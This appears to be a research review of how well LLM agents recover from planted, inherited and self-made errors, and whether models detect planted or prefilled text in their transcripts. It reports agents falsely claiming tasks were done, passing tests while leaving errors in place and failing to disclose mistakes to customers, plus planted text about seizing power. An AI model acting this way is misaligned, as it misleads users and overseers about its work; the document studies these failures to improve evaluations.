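An experimenter who invents a successful result creates the 28% cell. Executing the call instead would have raised the completion rate to 49%. The effect could be reversed for a planted mistake. These tasks usually needed the missing change, but no one needs the refund on order 4471, and the agent has less to do if it was never issued. An invented result can therefore make a test too hard if the imaginary action was useful, or too easy if it was harmful.

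The models' behavior depended on the environment as well as the transcript. After a success message, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the change was missing and in 10% when it was present. They often acted as if they had detected the missing change, but not often enough to avoid the loss.

A false failure message caused a different problem, duplicate records. In 40 of the 65 tasks, the original call had added a record to the database. When the transcript falsely reported that this call had failed, Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second record in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 11% to 19%, which could be chance. A refund agent that behaved like Claude would pay some customers twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the actual state before any retry,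 and counting duplicate effects as well as task success.

Six more models continued from the same frozen points. The interaction was positive for all eight models, from 2 points for GPT-4o-mini to 62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-4o. It was clearly above zero for seven models at the 95% level and for six at the stricter 97.5% level that the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-4o-mini, which fell short at both levels, repeated the original request in more than half of its runs in every combination, so the message may have had little effect on it.

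GPT-5.5 was the only model that continued its own run, and it did so only on AppWorld. In every other case, a model was given another model's actions as if they were its own. The experiments therefore don't show whether models would respond the same way to a history they had produced themselves.

### Handing on a whole failed run

An experimenter can also guarantee a match by keeping a failed run together with the environment it left behind. Letta, a company that makes software for managing agents' memory and context, built a benchmark this way and described it in *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025). GPT-4o-mini attempted command-line tasks from the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, and five stronger models took over its failed attempts.

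The models took over an altered environment with either no history, a summary of the earlier actions, or the full list of actions. The altered environment alone lowered performance, the summary lowered it further, and the full list gave the worst results. The history was accurate whenever it was given, so a match between transcript and environment does not by itself make the history helpful.

Average success fell from 26.3% on Terminal-Bench to 11.2% on Recovery-Bench. This drop may overstate how much taking over lowers success, because Recovery-Bench keeps only tasks that GPT-4o-mini failed, and these are probably harder than average. The comparison between the three conditions avoids this problem.

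The models also ranked differently at recovery than on the original tasks. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on the original tasks, at 34.8%, but came third at recovery. GPT-5 came first at recovery after scoring only 20.2% on the original tasks. The model with the lowest original score, o4-mini, recovered much more often than GPT-4.1. Letta concludes that recovery is a separate ability from solving a task from the beginning. That is plausible, but five models are too few to establish how closely the two abilities are related.

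The scores and rankings are now out of date. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* page lists version 1.0 as legacy, and several entries from May 2026 on version 2.1 scored between 59% and 75%. The versions differ, so these figures don't measure progress exactly, but the models Letta tested are well behind current ones.

Results from newer studies are more mixed on whether an accurate history helps. *ContinuityBench* interrupted GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through tasks and resumed them from the live environment. A summary alone worked better than a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 settings, close to an even split.

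KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found the opposite of Letta's result. They interrupted a Qwen model's coding runs, froze the files and had three open models take over. The models solved 6.1 to 14.9 percentage points more of the tasks with the full record of earlier actions than with the files alone. The record also cut the median number of actions and tool results in a run by more than half.

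The runs in KC and Budathoki's study had been interrupted and were not necessarily failing, and in 61 of 181 cases the files already contained a working solution. The history may therefore have been more useful than a record of a failed attempt. But the gains were also large when the earlier agent had just failed a test and begun to respond, reaching 19.4 points for one model. The instructions may matter too, because they presented the history as evidence from the past and told the models to verify the files before relying on it. In a planted-mistake test, such a warning would prompt some of the checking that the experimenter wants to measure.

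Letta's broader point about rankings has some newer support. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that took over from the same histories. Given an organised summary of the earlier work, Claude Sonnet 5 was best at finding the code relevant to a problem, while GPT-5.4 was best at continuing in line with what had already happened. Neither task measured recovery from failure specifically.

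That benchmark's design also affects what the second ranking means. In 386 of its 739 continuation tasks, the model worked with a simulated order service and could call tools. In another 148, it read messages about changes to files and wrote a progress report, but had no files to inspect. Never checking the history against the environment doesn't lower a model's score on those 148 tasks, but it could make the model do badly as a refund agent.

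## Do planted mistakes predict how agents handle real ones?

Planted mistakes have predicted some patterns in how agents handle real errors, but they can't show how often agents repair those errors. In unedited runs on desktop tasks, agents repaired about half of their own errors. When models took over just after a real error that had silently changed some data, they corrected about 2% of those errors. These studies count different errors and define repair differently, so neither figure can serve as the true rate for checking a planted-mistake test.

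### How planted and natural errors differ

A planted mistake may be too easy to notice. Dokme and colleagues argue that most injected errors are marked by a failure message or a missing confirmation, which alerts the agent. An agent's own error usually has no such sign. If an agent enables roaming on the wrong phone line, for instance, the tool returns a success message. This criticism applies to Gumaan's rejected calls and to the lost confirmations in *UndoBench*, but not to planted calls that the software accepts, such as the refund of order 4471.

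Planted mistakes may also differ in kind from the ones agents make. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents to their root causes. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing records from the wrong year, made up 57.3% of those causes. In GUI-Reflection, a training set with injected errors, 71.2% of root causes were execution errors such as invalid clicks. Injection may not fully explain the difference, because the share of execution errors was even higher (84.3%) in AgentNet, whose errors come from human demonstrations.

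Real errors can also stay hidden for many steps. In Hu and colleagues' sample, 78.1% became evident three or more steps after the root cause, with a median of 17 steps. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent, running on Kimi-K3, failed to open the order history at step 3 and kept building on that mistake. The error surfaced only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished. A test that scores only the agent's next step after a planted mistake can't show how the agent handles an error that stays hidden this long.

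These figures describe errors that ended in failure. Hu and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest action that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have completed the task. The figures therefore leave out errors that agents fixed, which were probably easier to see.

An experimenter can make planted errors more realistic by copying the kinds that agents make. In *ParaRecover*, Guan, Yin and Shen (2026) drew up 14 error types, some of them from recorded runs, and inserted them into correct runs. Their benchmark also includes recorded runs with real errors. But they break down the detailed results for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-flash by error type and not by source, so those results don't show whether the models handle planted and real errors differently.

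A realistic error may still be one the tested model would not have made. A model may drop a foreign step because it doesn't fit, as Macar and colleagues found with handwritten sentences in a chain of thought. Taking errors from real runs doesn't solve this problem if the runs came from a different model.

### Real errors passed to other models

Dokme and colleagues built SecondChance from errors that agents made in their own attempts at tasks. Ten open-weight models attempted 487 tasks and produced 4,568 usable runs. A program replayed each run, successful or not, and flagged changes to data that departed from the task's reference solution. It flagged 1,886 possible errors.

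The researchers then sorted these candidates into 55 groups by environment, kind of error and model size. They took one from each group in turn, with at most two per task, without looking at how any model later recovered. The program had to be able to restore each candidate exactly by replaying its run. Since an action can differ from the reference without being wrong, a language model scanned the selected candidates for doubtful cases, which were then reviewed individually.

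This produced 129 checkpoints, each a saved transcript and environment just after one error. Of these, 38 come from τ²-bench (customer service for telecom and banking), 37 from BFCL (scripted series of requests) and 54 from AppWorld. Individual reviews support 27 of the 129, and the evidence for the other 102 comes from the program and the scan, so a few may not be real errors. Because the selection was balanced, the benchmark doesn't show how common each kind of error is.

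Twelve models continued from these checkpoints with each of the four levels of help described earlier: none, a notice that an earlier action was wrong, the location of that action, or a repair plan. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol were not tested on AppWorld, which leaves 5,760 continuations.

The errors are natural, but the models rarely continued from their own. Each checkpoint comes from one model's run, so this can have happened in at most 516 of the 5,760 continuations, or 9%. It never happened for GPT-6.1-sol, the best performer, because all the errors came from open-weight models. The agent's entire side of the history was therefore off-policy for GPT-6.1-sol. A transcript with a planted mistake can be less off-policy than this if the tested model wrote the rest of it.

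### What the models did next

After an error like enabling roaming on the wrong line, some models continued with the customer's request and never mentioned the error. Others made further changes to the same line, such as enabling roaming again or buying data for it. When the customer-service error was fixable, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B left it in place and changed the affected item again in about a quarter of their runs.

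GPT-6.1-sol behaved differently depending on the help it received. At one customer-service checkpoint, when it was told which action was wrong, it fixed the error and then told the customer, using 14 model calls. When given a repair plan at the same checkpoint, it asked the customer first and used 18 calls.

To recover completely in SecondChance, the agent must correct the error, finish the task and leave other protected data intact. In customer service, it must also achieve what the customer asked for, follow the company's policy, make no false claims and tell the customer about the error. The table shows results for four of the twelve models and the total.

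| Model | Corrected, no help | Complete recovery, no help | Corrected, repair plan | Complete recovery, repair plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 21% | 16% | 43% | 27% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3% | 3% | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 19% | 5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1% | 1% | 14% | 3% |
| All 12 models | 2% | 2% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol's lead is partly due to the choice of environments. It wasn't tested on AppWorld, where no model completed more than 11% of recoveries even with a plan. On BFCL with a plan, Gemma-4-31B completed 9 of 37 recoveries and GPT-6.1-sol completed 7.

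The rates also include errors that no agent could have fixed. In one BFCL run, the user asked the agent to add Zeta Corp's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this at that point, so it placed an order to buy one share and told the user that the stock was on the watchlist. A correction counts only if the order book returns to its original state. An agent can cancel the order but not delete it, so cancelling would be a sensible response but would not count as a correction.

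When Dokme and colleagues counted only the τ²-bench and BFCL errors with a proven fix, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Across all three environments, 12 of the 57 errors with a proven fix were never corrected by any model.

The limits on reasoning may also have lowered the scores. The researchers turned reasoning off for the Qwen3 models and GPT-5.4-mini, and set it to low for GPT-6.1-sol and the gpt-oss models. Tsui found that Qwen3 models corrected planted errors far more often with reasoning on, so more reasoning might also help with inherited errors.

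### Why correction, success and disclosure need separate scores

An agent can finish a task without repairing its earlier error, as in 40 of the 84 successful AppWorld continuations. Dokme and colleagues separately tested GPT-5.5 on the fixable errors. Without help, it passed the task's test in 36 of 54 customer-service runs but never corrected the error. It corrected the error in 29 runs when given a repair plan.

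How well a task's test shows whether the agent corrected the error depends on what the test checks. BFCL compares the data with a reference after each request, and every run that passed had corrected the error.

An agent can also correct an error and still fail the task. With a plan, models corrected the error in 72 BFCL runs but left the task unfinished in 35 of them. Models corrected the error at some point in 84 plan-assisted BFCL runs but later undid the correction in 13 of them, so a grader has to check the data both right after the repair and at the end of the run.

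Telling the customer about an error is separate from both. On the fixable customer-service errors, Qwen3-4B with a plan told the customer about the error in 67% of its runs but corrected it in only 17%. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer in 74% of its runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even counting runs in which it received a notice or the error's location. A score based only on the final data would not show this difference.

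The rule for disclosure can change the results a lot. Dokme and colleagues let the agent fix the error before telling the customer, but they also tried a stricter rule that required it to explain the error and get the customer's agreement first. Under the stricter rule, GPT-6.1-sol's complete recoveries, out of 54 runs per level of help, fell from 20 to 9 without help and from 32 to 2 when it knew the error's location. With a plan they fell only from 44 to 43, because the plan told the model to ask first. Knowing the location therefore appeared to hurt the model under the stricter rule, although it had helped under the looser one.

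### Errors that a model failed to catch itself

Tsui collected maths and factual errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each error in a user's message to the model that had made it. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the questions.

As with planted errors, a correction here suggests that the model already had the knowledge, but a miss doesn't show that the model lacked it. The figures therefore give only a lower bound on the share of uncaught errors that the models could have caught. The bound doesn't cover the errors they did catch, which are missing from the sample.

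Even the lower bound is uncertain. The 4.3% has a margin of error of 3.4 points, and a model that tries a question again may get it right without noticing the error. Asking the question again without showing the error would measure how often that happens.

Tsui's data also allow a rough comparison of planted and natural errors for two of these models. The table shows how often each model reached the right answer when the error was in the user's message.

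| Source of the error | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4.1 for the test (GSM8K-SC) | 65.2% | 89.5% |
| Recorded from a language model's solution (PRM800K-SC) | 18.1% | 57.6% |
| Made by the tested model and left uncorrected | 9.9% | 6.4% |

The planted errors were by far the easiest to correct, as critics of the method would expect, but the questions also differed, and those in GSM8K-SC are school-level problems. When Tsui removed the two hardest sets of questions from the last row, the rates rose only to 12.4% and 12.5%, so the difficulty of those sets explains little of the gap. Selection could explain much more, because the last row includes only items that the tested model had already got wrong. The table is a good reason not to use scores on planted errors to predict how agents handle real ones, but it doesn't show that planting made the errors easier to correct.

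Selection also affects the best evidence on agents' own errors. Hu and colleagues had agents take over failed runs up to 25 steps after the root cause, without any warning. Kimi-K3 noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs, although it solved 66.9% of MyPCBench tasks from a clean start. The detection rate would probably be higher if the sample included errors it had fixed immediately.

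### Self-recovery in unedited runs

Duan and colleagues included those quickly fixed errors. They studied unedited records of agent runs and counted any incorrect state that might lead to failure as an error, including wrong tool calls, misread instructions, and repeated actions that stall progress. An agent counts as self-recovered when the record shows that the error, or the obstacle it caused, is gone. The agent doesn't have to finish the task or admit the mistake, and it can take a different route instead of undoing anything.

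In one example, an agent looking for a flight on Delta's website typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the site to resume the search. This error appeared on the screen at once and did no lasting damage, unlike a refund on the wrong order.

Agents recovered from 54.8% of 1,202 errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% of 201 errors on web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4%, Kimi K2.5 from 52.7% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%. Because each model faced its own errors, the ranking may partly reflect how hard those errors were to recover from.

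The annotation could have raised the rates. Two language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every annotation, and all of them could see the complete run. An error is easier to spot if the agent later reacts to it, so the annotators may have missed some silent errors that the agent never repaired.

Agents completed 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% when they recovered from none and 18.0% when they recovered from only some. Differences in task difficulty may explain part of this gap, since an agent is more likely both to repair its errors and to finish when the task is easy.

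Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from a recovery. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of a different type. This could also happen without any learning, because if an agent has recovered from one misplaced click, such clicks are easy to fix in that application and the agent is likely to recover from the next one too. Planting the same second error after histories with and without an earlier recovery would separate the two explanations.

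### Comparing planted, inherited and own errors

The rates in these studies are far apart, but they measure different things.

| Errors | Model that continued | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All annotated errors in unedited desktop runs (Duan and colleagues) | The one that made the error | Error or obstacle gone | 54.8% |
| Planted in the model's own turn, school maths (Tsui) | 14 models without extended reasoning | Right answer | 18.3% |
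| Own uncaught errors, shown in a user's message (Tsui) | The one that made the error | Right answer | 4.3% to 10.8% |
| Real changes to data, no help (Dokme and colleagues) | Mostly other models | Data corrected | 2% |

The first and last rows aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that agents repair their own errors much better than inherited ones. SecondChance excludes failed tool calls and any error that left the data unchanged, which removes many of the easy cases that Duan and colleagues counted. The models, tasks and reasoning settings also differ.

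Success on the task is weak evidence that a model repaired an error, whether the error was planted, inherited or the model's own. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models reached correct maths answers without rejecting a planted false claim. Models also passed AppWorld tests with inherited errors still in place, and they completed the task in about a fifth of the unedited runs in which they had recovered from none of their own errors.

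How well a model does tasks from a clean start also poorly predicts how well it recovers from mistakes. AM-Thinking-32B had the best maths scores in Li and Goyal's study but often failed after a planted distraction. Letta's models ranked differently when they inherited failed runs, and Kimi-K3 missed most of the errors in its own failures.

Models also fail to correct errors they are able to correct. The evidence is strongest for planted errors, because adding "Wait" prompts many corrections while giving the model no information. For inherited errors, GPT-5.5 corrected many more with a repair plan, but the plan also described what was wrong. For models' own errors, the only evidence is Tsui's lower bound.

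None of these studies compares all three kinds of error in the same model at the same step of the same task. Hu and colleagues planted no errors, but they come closest to comparing a model's own errors with inherited ones. They trained a second model on recoveries and had it take over Kimi-K3's failures. It did better than Kimi-K3 when it took over soon after the root cause, though its training may explain the advantage.

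A direct comparison could start from a step where the refund agent sometimes refunds the wrong order on its own. The experimenter would save each such run right after the error, including runs where the agent soon fixes it. At the same step, they would substitute another model's wrong refund and, separately, one made by swapping two digits in the order number. They would execute each call in a fresh copy of the shop's system, have the same agent continue, and judge recovery by the same criterion. If all three calls refunded order 4471, only the text around the call would differ, such as the reasoning that led to it.

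## Can models tell that a step was planted, and does that spoil the test?

Some models can recognise a planted step when asked about it, but they rarely mention it unprompted. This ability, called prefill awareness, can spoil a test of recovery. A model may reject the planted step because it did not write that step, rather than because the step is wrong, and its continuation will look like good self-correction either way.

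Suppose the refund agent notices that the call for order 4471 isn't written the way it writes calls. It checks the order more carefully than it would check its own work, finds the mistake and reverses the refund. The score then overstates how well it would catch a mistake of its own. The score can also be too low, if the agent instead tells the customer that it never issued the refund and leaves the reversal to someone else.

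Overstating self-correction is probably the bigger problem, because models correct errors in a user's message far more readily than errors in their own turn, and a model that recognizes a step as not its own may treat it like a user's error. Recognition therefore makes high correction scores more doubtful than low ones. A model that leaves a planted mistake in place has not rejected the step on any grounds, so recognition is a poor explanation for the low correction rates in Tsui's experiments.

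### Planted preferences

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang and colleagues worded each preference question seven ways and kept the question for a model only if the model chose the same option every time. They chose harmless subjects because a model that rejects planted text about seizing power may do so only because the text is harmful, regardless of who wrote it.

They then planted text arguing for the other option in an unfinished chain of thought, the first 25 or so words of the reply, or a finished past turn. In the main tests, the tested model had written this text on request, but it was still off-policy because the model would not have produced it when answering the question.

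The researchers took two measurements. For detection, they asked the model after its reply whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first. For resistance, a second model judged whether the final answer departed from the planted position. Untouched conversations showed how often a model disowned its own text, and the researchers combined the two error rates in one score:

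$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr(\text{“me”} \mid \text{own text}) + \Pr(\text{“not me”} \mid \text{planted text})\big)$$

A model that always answers "me" scores 50%, the same as guessing.

Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9% to 35% of the planted texts that opposed its preferences, depending on where they were placed, and none of the texts that had been left unaltered. When the planted text was thinking, its balanced accuracy was 67.6% and it resisted in 48.6% of cases. Four of the eight models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3) disowned almost nothing.

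### Does recognition cause resistance?

Opus 4.5 often did one without the other. The table shows the share of all its replies in each of the two mixed groups.

| Planted text | Disowned it but followed it | Resisted it but claimed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished thinking | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the reply | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, positions and directions of argument, the correlation between balanced accuracy in detection and resistance was 0.08, close to the 0 that would mean no linear relationship. A model's detection score is therefore almost useless for predicting how often it resists.

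But that correlation is between averages, so it could hide a link within individual replies. The figures for planted thinking imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about 68% of the passages it disowned and 39% of those it claimed. Recognising the edit may have helped it resist, but the effect may also have run the other way, because the detection question came after the reply. When Opus 4.5 explained its verdicts on planted past turns, it cited a contradiction in half of them, typically one it had created by resisting the planted turn in its later answer.

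As a control, Wang and colleagues also planted text that argued for the option the model already preferred. The odds of resisting were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high for opposing text as for agreeing text, depending on the model. This shows that the position the text argues for matters, but it doesn't rule out that models rejected text because they hadn't written it. A model that ignored all planted text and answered afresh would produce the same pattern, because its answer would contradict the opposing text and match the agreeing text.

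The researchers got better evidence by having other models rephrase the planted text without changing its argument. This raised the odds of detection about fivefold for Opus 4.5, sixfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23-fold for Claude Haiku 4.5, but had no clear effect on resistance overall. If models resisted the planted text because it seemed foreign, they should have resisted the rephrased version more. At least in this experiment, models seem to have returned to their usual answers mostly because they preferred those answers.

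### What gives planted text away

Opus 4.5's detection rate for planted thinking rose to 95% under the strongest prompting. But 97% of its explanations for those verdicts cited an unusual structure, mainly the visible thinking tag used in place of a real reasoning block. A model's explanation may not give the actual cause of its answer, but the use of this tag probably explains much of the 95% rate. For planted openings, Opus 4.5 mostly cited a voice unlike its own (77% of explanations) and claims of tastes or experiences it doesn't have (57%).

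The wording of the question also affects detection. Opus 4.5 detected tampering less often when the question did not mention it, and more often when the model could reason first or received a list of signs to look for. A warning in the system prompt, before the model had replied, raised detection by 24 to 28 points and resistance by 17 to 45. In untouched conversations with a past turn, the warning also raised the share of replies in which Opus 4.5 abandoned its own earlier position from 1% to 12%.

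A model with a low detection rate may still be sensitive to style. Gemma 3 27B denied writing 1% of texts rewritten in capital letters with many exclamation marks, but 96% of texts rewritten in a cute internet dialect full of stuttering and misspelled words. Planted text escapes notice if it is close enough to the model's own style, and how close it must be varies between models.

### Who wrote this transcript?

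Wang and colleagues also asked models about whole agent runs. They had six models work on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, then showed each model its own runs and those of others. They did the same with ordinary chats that an automated auditor had conducted. The table gives balanced accuracy for three models under different wordings of the question.

| Model | SWE-bench, basic question | SWE-bench, no mention of insertion | SWE-bench, detailed explanation | Chats, basic question |
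|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 52.7% | 86.3% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 42.2% | 58.2% | 74.0% |

A model with a general ability to recognise its own work should not do well on code and fail on chats, or the reverse. These models were more likely using cues that happened to distinguish their own work from others' in one setting, such as the format of tool calls or the length of the run.

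One such cue is whether the work succeeded. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to identify a SWE-bench run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini read a run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with passing tests, and wrote that it remembered "the whole thinking process". This bias complicates tests of recovery because a planted mistake often makes the run look like a failure. The model may then answer "not me" without having recognised anything about the author. Opus 4.6 instead denied writing almost every run, including most of its own successful ones.

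Another cue came from the researchers' own software. Their evaluation program, Inspect, had stored an identifier with each GPT-5.2 message. When they reloaded the saved transcripts and sent them to another provider's model, Inspect added the identifier to the end of each message as a block of encoded text. The tested model could read this text, but the transcript viewer didn't display it. Opus 4.5 cited the identifier as a reason for denying that it had written one transcript, saying it would not put hidden tracking data in its replies. On one set of chats, its attribution rate differed by 24 percentage points with and without the identifiers.

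In tests that have a model continue a transcript of misaligned actions, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the transcripts. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 itself misbehaving, so they could not measure how often it would disown its own. The UK AI Security Institute also runs this type of test.

### Silence when nobody asks

Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 conversations with text from another source to see whether models would point out the replacement unprompted. When they asked 14 models to rate how suspicious a given turn was, Opus 4.6 did best, with about an 80% chance of rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one. Opus 4.6 hadn't written the original turns either, so this measures its ability to detect a turn that doesn't match the others, not its ability to recognise its own writing.

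When the researchers only asked for a continuation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, they inserted a reply about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of tampering at 100 out of 100 when asked about it, but when asked only to continue the conversation, it did so without mentioning the inserted reply.

Planted text can still affect a model that doesn't mention it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how certain five chat models were of the next token while reading replies to the same 20 prompts. Each model was more certain when reading its own replies than when reading any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and clearest in those with about 70 billion. A planted step from another model could therefore make the tested model less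 certain, and perhaps more likely to change course, even if the step contained no mistake.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models can report a prefill when asked, but that this relies on a different mechanism, which becomes active only just before the model answers. If so, a model's denial at the end of a run that it wrote a step is weak evidence that it treated the step as foreign while it worked.

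### Edited reasoning and newer models

Models detect edits to their chains of thought even less reliably. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave four open reasoning models science, general-knowledge and maths questions, and modified half of their chains of thought. Even when warned that this might happen, the models mostly did only slightly better than chance at detecting the changes, and often no better than chance when the second half of a chain was missing. In early tests without the warning, they performed at chance.

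The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's. This suggests that they looked for oddities in the text and had no special knowledge of how they reason. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on general-knowledge questions, but they found a paraphrased or deleted step in only a few per cent.

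Napa and colleagues describe informal experiments from 2025 with a similar result. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b seldom flagged edits to their reasoning, though they were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. A planted mistake is meant to affect a decision, so these averages may understate how often models would notice one. None of the edits in the 2026 study was designed to be a plausible wrong step.

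*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) provides the newest measurements. It replaced the word "the" with an unrelated word whenever a model wrote it. Across 19 open models, 12% to 48% of the affected replies still gave the right answer, depending on the model, but fewer than 0.1% stated that a word had been substituted. Models that did remark on the odd word usually attributed it to a typo, a joke or the user. Qwen2.5-72B noticed "Rowboat" in its answer, apologised and said it had meant to write something else. The results show that a model can correct planted text while treating it as its own mistake, but they are only a rough guide to how models treat a single plausible mistake, because the swaps were crude and frequent enough to make most replies incoherent.

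There is little evidence on the strongest current models. The newest model Wang and colleagues tested is Claude Opus 4.6, and Cetoli used only open models that fit on one 48-gigabyte graphics card. Napa and colleagues expect closed frontier models to be the best at detecting edits, but could not plant reasoning in them. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, but this concerns whether a prefill steers the model, not whether the model recognises it. The Claude models did best in several of these tests, so newer ones may be harder to fool than the open models.

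### From preferences to refunds

The preference questions may be a poor guide to factual and tool-use errors, because a preference has no right answer and the model can only compare the planted text with what it would usually choose. A refund agent, however, can check order 4471 against the customer's message and correct the mistake without judging who made it.

Models do seem to reject a planted position that is plainly wrong while still treating it as their own. Wang and colleagues ran a second set of questions about ethics and about statements such as one making gaining power the model's highest priority. With planted thinking, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. In one case, the planted answer was that waking a niece for school is wrong. Asked for a final answer, Opus 4.5 called it acceptable and added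 that its first response had been "overthinking it". This is encouraging for tests with planted mistakes, though ethics questions test a model's judgement rather than its use of evidence in a transcript.

The cues also differ. A refund call with two swapped digits has no distinctive writing style and expresses no preferences, so it gives a model fewer clues than a paragraph that argues for a preference. On the other hand, an agent's transcript has many conventions that an experimenter can break by accident, and Opus 4.5 told authors apart better in SWE-bench runs than in chats. The main test also kept only questions that Opus 4.5 answered consistently, and the model resisted prefills more on those questions. An agent's choices at a difficult step may be much less stable.

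### How to check a test

Experimenters can make a planted step harder to recognise by matching the tested model's style. When Wang and colleagues showed each model five of its own untouched replies before it wrote the planted text, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for thinking, from 35% to 0% for openings, and from 9% to 0% for past turns. Resistance also fell, though by less, so matching the style can change the result the experimenter wants to measure. Asking a different model to imitate the style may make the planted step easier to recognise. In the conversations with one replaced turn, several models found imitated and paraphrased turns slightly more suspicious than other replacements.

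Formatting is easier to control because hidden tags like Inspect's appear in the raw requests, but experimenters can remove only the cues they have thought of.

Untouched transcripts from the tested model show how often it disowns or rechecks its own work. They should resemble the planted ones in length, format and success, or the success bias will distort the comparison. They can't separate a reaction to the author from a reaction to the mistake, though, so the experimenter also needs a neutral edit, in this case a correct step written by the same method as the wrong one. Let $V$ be the share of runs in which the agent rechecks the step. Then

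$$\text{effect of origin} = V(\text{correct, planted}) - V(\text{correct, own})$$

$$\text{effect of the mistake} = V(\text{wrong, planted}) - V(\text{correct, planted})$$

Suppose the agent rechecks 10% of its own correct refunds, 30% of planted correct ones and 70% of planted wrong ones. Planting then accounts for 20 points of the 60-point increase, and the mistake accounts for 40. This split is approximate because an agent may look for signs that someone else wrote the step only after something seems wrong.

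*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) uses a similar control for harmful prefills. Its "placebo" is a harmless passage from the model's own replies, cut to the same length as the harmful prefill. If the model disowns both equally, it isn't reacting only to the harmful content. The placebos cover topics such as photosynthesis, which would stand out in a refund conversation, so an agent test should use a placebo that fits the task.

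Finally, experimenters need to score detection and behaviour separately. They can let the agent finish without hinting at tampering, score the repair, and ask whether the agent wrote the planted step in a separate copy of the transcript that stops just after it. This keeps the question from influencing the repair and the agent's own correction from serving as a clue. If the agent recovers equally often from steps it says it wrote and steps it says it didn't, recognition is unlikely to explain its score. If it recovers more often from steps it says it didn't write, the result is harder to interpret, because an agent is more likely both to deny writing an obvious mistake and to repair it.
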